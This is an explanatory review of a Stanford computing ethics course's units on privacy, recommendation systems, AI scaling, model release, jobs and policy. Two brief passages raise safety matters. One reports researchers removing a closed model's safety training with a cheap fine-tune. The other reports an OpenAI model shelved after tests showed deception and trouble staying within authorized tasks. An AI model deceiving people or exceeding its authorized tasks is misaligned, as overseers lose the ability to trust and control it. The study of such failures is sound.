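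Sweeney estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of Americans, so the risk was not limited to public figures like Weld. In his slides, Sahami multiplies about 42,000 ZIP codes by 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two sexes, which gives roughly 2.5 billion combinations for a country of 330 million people. Encryption does not solve the problem, because researchers normally have to decrypt data before they can analyze it.

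Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that one has an extra person's row. A randomized procedure K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr(K(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(K(D′) ∈ S).

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so anyone who sees the result can learn very little about whether the extra person was in the data. With ε = 0.1, adding someone can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

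Sahami's example is a survey asking students whether they have ever violated Stanford's Honor Code. Each student secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, the student answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the student flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is a truthful answer or the result of the second flip.

The professor can still estimate the true share of violators, p. Half the students answer truthfully and a quarter say "yes" because of the coins, so the expected share of "yes" answers is y = p/2 + 1/4, and p = 2y − 1/2. If 35% say "yes", the estimate is 20%. A violator says "yes" with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is at most 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

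The method is much more accurate for large groups. If 35% answer "yes", the standard error of the estimate is nearly 10 percentage points for 100 students but only about 1 point for 10,000. The same problem led to a dispute over the 2020 census. The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because it considered older protections too weak against re-identification. Kenny and colleagues found in 2021 that the new system undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts, which matters when states redraw electoral districts.

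Differential privacy also does not prevent a company from guessing accurately about someone from general patterns. In one study that Sahami covers, researchers used data from 58,466 volunteers to predict personal traits from Facebook "likes". Leaving one volunteer out would barely change the model, and it would still predict that person's traits.

### Facial recognition and the legal remedies

Students apply these ideas to facial recognition in two of the Friday sections. One of the unit's main examples is Clearview AI, which collected photos from the web and sold police a tool for identifying the people in them. Nobody in the photos had agreed to this, and a person can't change their face after a leak as they would a password.

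In his slides on facial recognition, Sahami separates two sources of racial bias. A program that learns to classify faces does worse on groups with few photos in its training data, which has often meant darker-skinned people, especially women. But when police search for a match in a database of mugshots, having more photos of a group raises the chance of a false match. Both problems can harm Black Americans, and adding more of their photos would help with the first but might worsen the second.

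In one London police trial of facial recognition, 102 of 104 alerts were false. Even a fairly accurate program could produce similar numbers in a crowd. If it scanned 100,000 faces, only a couple of them belonging to wanted people, and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alerts and at most a couple of correct ones. The trial's figure is a good reason for police not to treat an alert as proof, but it is weaker evidence of how often the software misjudges a face.

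Better accuracy would not resolve all the objections to facial recognition. In 2022, guards at Radio City Music Hall in New York stopped Kelly Conlon, a lawyer accompanying her daughter's Girl Scout troop, after a facial recognition system correctly identified her and her law firm. San Francisco banned city agencies from using the technology in 2019, but in 2024 its voters gave the police more freedom to install cameras and fly drones.

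The legal part of the unit compares the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with California's privacy laws. As Sahami presents them, the GDPR requires people to opt in, while California mostly lets them opt out, with an exception for children under 16. California's rules cover companies above a certain size, and individuals can sue only over data breaches. Under the GDPR, people can sue for damages when a company violates their rights, and regulators can fine it up to 4% of its global revenue. (A table in Reich's slides gives nearly the opposite impression of who can sue, although an earlier slide in the same lecture agrees with Sahami.)

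Much of American privacy law relies on notice and consent, in which a company discloses its practices and users accept or leave. Reich argues that this works only if people can make informed choices and the market offers them real alternatives. He cites an experiment that gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a traceable $12 card, then let them swap. Half of those with the anonymous card kept it, but only 9% of those with the traceable card gave up $2 for anonymity. People seem to value privacy more when they already have it, so a company's default settings may matter more than its privacy policy.

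Students also hear the case against the GDPR, including complaints that it is expensive to follow and has strengthened the largest companies. Reich's alternatives range from comprehensive regulation, which he acknowledges is paternalistic, to opt-in consent and limits on how companies use data after collecting it.

### The social network simulation

The platforms unit covers free speech, content moderation and antitrust, but its graded assignment is about recommendations. In Stanford's *Assignment #3* (2026), students work for SocialNewsBook.net, a fictional social network that earns five cents whenever a user reads an article. They advise its executives on how to choose which articles to recommend.

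The simulation has left-leaning users, right-leaning users and ten news sources arranged from left to right. A left-leaning user reads 70% of the articles from the leftmost source, 30% from the rightmost and something in between from the rest. Right-leaning users do the reverse. The network has to estimate these probabilities from what each user reads, starting from 50%.

Each day the network offers every user one article. It either "exploits" by picking the source the user seems most likely to read, or "explores" by picking a source at random, with better odds for sources the user seems to like. Articles that people read can then appear in their friends' feeds, up to ten a day for each user. For each place in a feed, the network either exploits by choosing the friend whose articles the user has the best record of reading, or explores by choosing a friend at random, again with better odds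 for better matches. Students set the probability of exploring at both stages.

The handout reports a run with 15 left and 15 right users over 500 days, with a 70% chance of exploring at the first stage and 30% at the second. Every pair of users starts with a medium link, meaning that each is expected to read half of what the network passes on from the other. By the end, 66 of the 105 left-left pairs and 62 of the 105 right-right pairs had strong links. None of the 225 left-right pairs did, and 146 of them had very weak links. Users read 82,828 of the 150,791 articles they saw, for revenue of $4,141.40. A second run in the lecture slides, with the same settings, produced 61 and 79 strong links within the two sides and again none between them.

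These results are less dramatic than they look. Given the reading probabilities in the handout, users in this run should read roughly 61% of the articles from their own side and 39% of those from the other. A link counts as strong above 60% and very weak below 40%, so fairly small differences put pairs in opposite categories. The overall reading rate of 55% also suggests that perhaps three in ten articles in the feeds still came from the other side. The slide caption claiming that users "almost never" see the other side's content by day 500 is probably too strong for these settings.

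More importantly, users' tastes never change in the simulation. A left-leaning user who sees only left-leaning articles for 500 days is just as left-leaning at the end. The simulation can therefore show sorting, in which a network learns what people like and gives them more of it, but not persuasion. It also leaves out reposting, which Sahami expects would make the sorting worse.

Students compare runs with little exploration to runs with a lot, then recommend a policy in a memo of about 600 words. They have to consider revenue, the company's long-term interests and how regulators might react. The handout lets them treat revenue under maximum exploration as the cost of running the network, so any profit has to come from showing people more of what they already like. This assumption makes the conflict between profit and diversity very clear, but it is not a finding.

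Experiments on social media suggest that showing people mostly like-minded content may do little by itself to change their views. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported in Nature in 2023 that cutting like-minded content on Facebook by about a third during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on polarization. But in a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed how many hostile partisan posts people saw, which shifted their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

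## How the AI unit moved from self-driving cars to frontier models

In 2019 the founders called the AI unit "autonomous systems" and taught AI mainly through machines that act without a human operator. The unit's assignment was the memo on self-driving vehicles at Stanford. By winter 2023 the unit was called "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems", according to an independent catalogue of computer ethics courses. The catalogue lists five units, including one on diversity, equity and inclusion in the technology sector. Stanford HAI's *Courses and Programs*, an undated listing from when Weinstein still taught the course, has the same five.

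The AI unit had changed to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, by winter 2025. Stanford Law School's listing for that quarter has four units. The one on diversity is gone, and the last is now about "the impact of generative AI". In the 2026 syllabus, that unit appears as "Frontier AI" in the table of units but still as "Generative AI" in the headings of the class sessions.

Reich was probably not teaching the course when the unit changed. His slides for the opening AI lecture of 2026 include some from winter 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and he describes that as the last time he taught the class. For one exercise that year, he had used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to write blurbs for System Error in the names of well-known people, and students guessed which blurbs were real.

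Reich spent 2024–25 on leave as a senior advisor to the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body then responsible for testing advanced models. *Robert Reich*, his official profile at NIST, the institute's parent agency, says he was to lead the institute's work with civil society organizations. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Reich traced the appointment to CS 182, because he had become increasingly interested in AI safety after he began teaching the course.

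On his return, he taught a separate course, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with a law professor and two computer scientists in autumn 2025 (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025). It spent a whole quarter on topics that CS 182 covers in about two weeks. Students wrote a philosophy paper and a policy memo, and designed a test for a risky capability of an AI model, such as deception.

### Scaling laws and the human in the loop

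Self-driving cars are still in the 2026 unit, but mostly as a philosophical example. Reich asks what moral code a car should follow in a terrible dilemma. Sahami gives the example of a car that can save five pedestrians only by swerving into a barrier and killing its driver. He also cites a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people approved of cars that would swerve this way but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers.

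The newer technical material begins with scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The loss L fell in a regular way as each of three quantities grew, provided the other two were not holding the model back:

L ∝ C^(−0.050), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ N^(−0.076)

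C is the computing power for training (used as efficiently as possible), D is the amount of training text, and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, ten times the text by about 20%, and ten times the parameters by about 16%. Halving the loss with computing power alone would take about a million times more of it.

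Those returns look poor, but they are predictable, so a company can estimate what a larger model will gain before paying for it. Sahami's slides on the history of AI describe performance as improving "in predictable way". This is true of the loss but much less true of particular skills or dangers, which the formulas do not cover. Hoffmann and colleagues also showed in 2022 that Kaplan's group had recommended models that were too large and trained on too little data. The course's readings do not include this correction.

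Sahami then explains why a low loss does not make a model useful. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, because that was a plausible continuation of the text. OpenAI paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained it further on their judgments to produce InstructGPT, which answered the question.

The lecture also sorts AI systems by how much control a person keeps. With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person decides, as when a judge reads a COMPAS score. With a human on the loop, the system acts but a person can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. Sahami applies all three to weapons. The AI may pick a target and wait for a person to fire, fire unless a person stops it, or fire with no human control.

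Keeping a person on the loop is not always safer. In 2018 a Waymo test vehicle hit a motorcyclist after its safety driver took over, and the company's chief executive said the software would have avoided the crash. Some Tesla drivers, by contrast, have trusted the car so much that they were not ready to take over when they had to.

### The release of GPT-2 and the dispute over open models

One of the Friday sections covers how a developer should release a model. The oldest case is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it published only a small version at first, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Students read OpenAI's account, a news report from the time, and a retrospective written five years later by Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

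Staged release gave outsiders time to study a weaker model before a stronger one arrived. It worked partly because OpenAI had few rivals. Waiting nine months adds little safety if somebody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Students also read a 2024 Washington Post report in which OpenAI employees said the company had rushed its safety tests to meet a launch date.

Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's 2019 study, later described release as a gradient. A developer can keep a model private, let people use it through a website or a programming interface, or publish its weights (the trained values) for anyone to download and run. The dispute over open models is about publishing the weights. Published weights let outside researchers inspect a model and small companies adapt it, but the developer cannot take them back.

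Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found that most research on misuse had not done this. Their test is sensible, but a lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that there is none, and the risk can change with each more capable model.

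Another reading, a policy brief by Henderson and colleagues, describes how researchers removed much of the safety training from GPT-3.5, a closed model. They spent less than 20 cents to train it further on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service. Keeping a model's weights closed rather than releasing them therefore protects less than it seems to if customers can retrain the model, though the company can still withdraw the service or screen what customers upload.

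### Effects on jobs and the people behind the data

Sahami's slides include an estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Exposed jobs are not necessarily lost, and the same passage notes that new occupations have historically offset the displacement of workers. Reich's slides are less precise, stating that 80% of US jobs have tasks "significantly affected" by language models. The best-known study behind that figure found that about 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

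The course applies its general claim about choices to software. In an experiment by GitHub, programmers using its Copilot assistant finished a task 55% faster than those without it. Sahami asks whether a company whose engineers become 25% more productive will take on more projects or hire fewer engineers, and calls both "human choices". That is fair for a single company, but competition may leave it less choice than the slide suggests. Another assigned study, by Perry and colleagues, found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure.

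On March 3 Reich publicly debated AI and work with the economist Bharat Chandar. Chandar had co-written a 2025 paper that found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the paper was assigned in Reich's governance course. At the debate, CS 182 students could hear about newer evidence than their reading list included.

The syllabus ends with a section on ghost work, the low-paid and mostly invisible labor of labeling data and checking what models produce. Students were to hear from data workers, watch a 60 Minutes report on Kenyans earning about $2 an hour, and read about Chileans opposing new data centers. This material gives a different picture of the workers Sahami's lecture describes ranking answers. The section may not have taken place, because the slides for the last class list facial recognition as that Friday's topic.

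### Incremental, structural and radical policies

Reich's March 9 lecture on policy choices starts from the claim that regulation normally comes late. Maryland chartered the Baltimore and Ohio, the first US railroad to carry passengers and freight regularly, in 1827, and Congress first regulated the industry in 1887. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and Congress created the Federal Communications Commission in 1934. Reich dates aircraft to 1903 and their regulation to 1958. These dates overstate the delays, since Congress had already required pilot licenses and aircraft safety certificates in 1926. Still, ChatGPT was just over three years old at the time of the lecture, so AI regulation was not late by these standards.

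Reich sorts the options by how much they would change:

- Incremental policies work within existing law and institutions. One example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave before its release. Reich's slides quote a complaint that the US AI Safety Institute, where he had just worked, "has no direct testing mandate", so companies could decline to cooperate.
- Structural policies create new rules or institutions, such as a federal agency for AI.
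- Radical policies change how the economy distributes work and income. Reich's first example is a tax on automation.

The case for the tax comes from a 2020 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, which both professors cite. The United States taxes labor at an average rate of about 25% and software and equipment at about 5%. Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax and a machine can do it for $110. With these taxes added, the worker costs the company $125 and the machine $115.50. The company buys the machine although the worker is cheaper before tax, and the public loses both the saving and some tax revenue.

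This is an argument for taxing the two alike, which a government could do by lowering taxes on labor, without having to define which software counts as automation. Equal rates would not save a job that a machine can do for half the price, and the faster AI improves, the more such jobs there will be. Reich's next option, a universal basic income, is meant for that case.

Three guests who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and Palantir joined the same class to discuss what happens inside companies while governments deliberate.

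### The memo on Anthropic and the Department of War

The unit's graded assignment was about a dispute that had become public only days earlier. Stanford University's *Anthropic, AI, and the US Department of War* (2026) sets out the facts as of late February. Since July 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had held a contract worth up to $200 million with the department, formerly the Department of Defense. Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that AI contractors accept "any lawful use" of their models. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow the models to be used for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that select targets without human decisions. Anthropic continued to support other uses, including intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

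The department had threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That designation would require other defense contractors to stop using Claude. The government had mostly used it against foreign-linked companies such as Huawei. Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to government orders. Presidents have used the law for ventilators and baby formula, but never to make a company supply a product that the company considered unsafe.

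Students wrote to Amodei and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. They had to answer five questions:

1. Is the line between the uses Anthropic accepts and the two it refuses defensible, and on what grounds may a company refuse something lawful?
2. How should Anthropic prepare for the Defense Production Act and the supply chain designation, and what precedent would they set?
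3. Does the prospect of war with Iran, which seemed close at the time, weaken the case for the limits or strengthen it?
4. What should Anthropic do now that OpenAI, Google and xAI have agreed to any lawful use?
5. What exactly should it do next, given that it may lose the contract anyway?

Students worked in groups of three or four and had 3,000 words for the memo. Each student had to interview three people, such as AI company staff, military personnel and veterans, security experts, legal scholars or civil society advocates. Each group therefore conducted nine to twelve interviews and summarized each in 150 to 250 words, so the summaries together could be as long as the memo.

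The interviews are probably the best protection against a one-sided memo. Students advise only Anthropic, and the instructions already call the government's conduct "coercion". A student who has talked to a recent veteran will at least have heard why the military might want fewer restrictions.

The class allowed students to use AI for the memo if they attached a list of the tools they used and every prompt they wrote. Reich's governance course required only an account of AI use, up to a page long, but any student whose work contained invented facts or sources failed. A list of prompts shows a grader how a student divided the work with a chatbot. It shows less when a student gives an AI agent one short instruction and the agent researches and drafts for an hour, and a grader cannot easily tell whether the list is complete. The governance course's rule against invented facts and sources is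 easier to enforce because a grader can check a source.

### Whether a company should refuse lawful uses

The best case for refusing is that the law has not caught up with the technology. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. This mattered less when analysts had to read the records by hand, but a capable model could combine them into profiles of nearly everyone. Reich had warned about this harm in the privacy unit. On weapons, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets alone. The developer is well placed to know this, and it has good reason not to sell a model for a use in which it expects the model to fail.

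The best case against refusing is that the president and Congress should decide, since voters can remove them and courts can overrule them, while nobody elected Amodei or the trust. If contractors can veto lawful missions, part of defense policy will depend on terms of service that a company can rewrite at any time, even in the middle of a war. Reich has objected to people inside companies making such decisions for everyone else. Refusing may also achieve little, since the department can turn to a competitor with fewer scruples.

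The democratic argument is stronger against a company that dictates policy than against one that declines a sale. If Anthropic refuses, the government can still cancel the contract and buy elsewhere, and Congress can change the law. The government would need a further justification to punish the company or compel it to supply the model, such as an emergency in which no other supplier will do. The limit on autonomous weapons is likely to last less long than the limit on mass surveillance, because better models would weaken at least the reliability objection to such weapons but would make surveillance easier.

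On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department then designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

Students writing for March 12 had to advise a company that the government had already blacklisted. The instructions had warned them that events would probably affect their recommendations.

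### How current the unit is

The readings are much older than the memo topic. Of the 18 required items in the five sessions on generative AI, 17 date from 2019 to 2024, and the other is the summary of Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Several are from the last months of 2024, so the list was probably put together for winter 2025 and hardly revised since. The optional readings still include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the memo instructions correctly describe as repealed.

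The choice of legislation is harder to defend. The course plan in the first lecture pairs generative AI with California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take safety precautions and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, four days before the first class, and Reich had already assigned it in his governance course. SB 1047 is still a good case for a debate about open models, but students would learn more from comparing it with SB 53.

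Since the course ended, some of Reich's policy options have moved closer to practice and others further away. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create an AI regulator within the Commerce Department. None has become law. The European Union's AI Act, another of Reich's structural examples, is taking effect more slowly than planned. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

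The readings on the technology have aged faster. GitHub's experiment found a 55% gain in speed on one short programming task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. That speed makes Sahami's question about hiring more pressing, but the 55% figure no longer gives students a realistic idea of the technology they are making decisions about.

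The reasons for withholding a model have also changed. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because people might misuse it. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, with reports of deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The course's readings on release are mostly about misuse by people, but an unreliable model can do damage inside the company before any release.

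In 2026 the memo made up for some of this, because students had to follow the news and interview people dealing with the dispute, but it covered only military use and government pressure. For the rest of the unit, a student who relied on the assigned readings would have gotten a good account of the arguments as they stood at the end of 2024.
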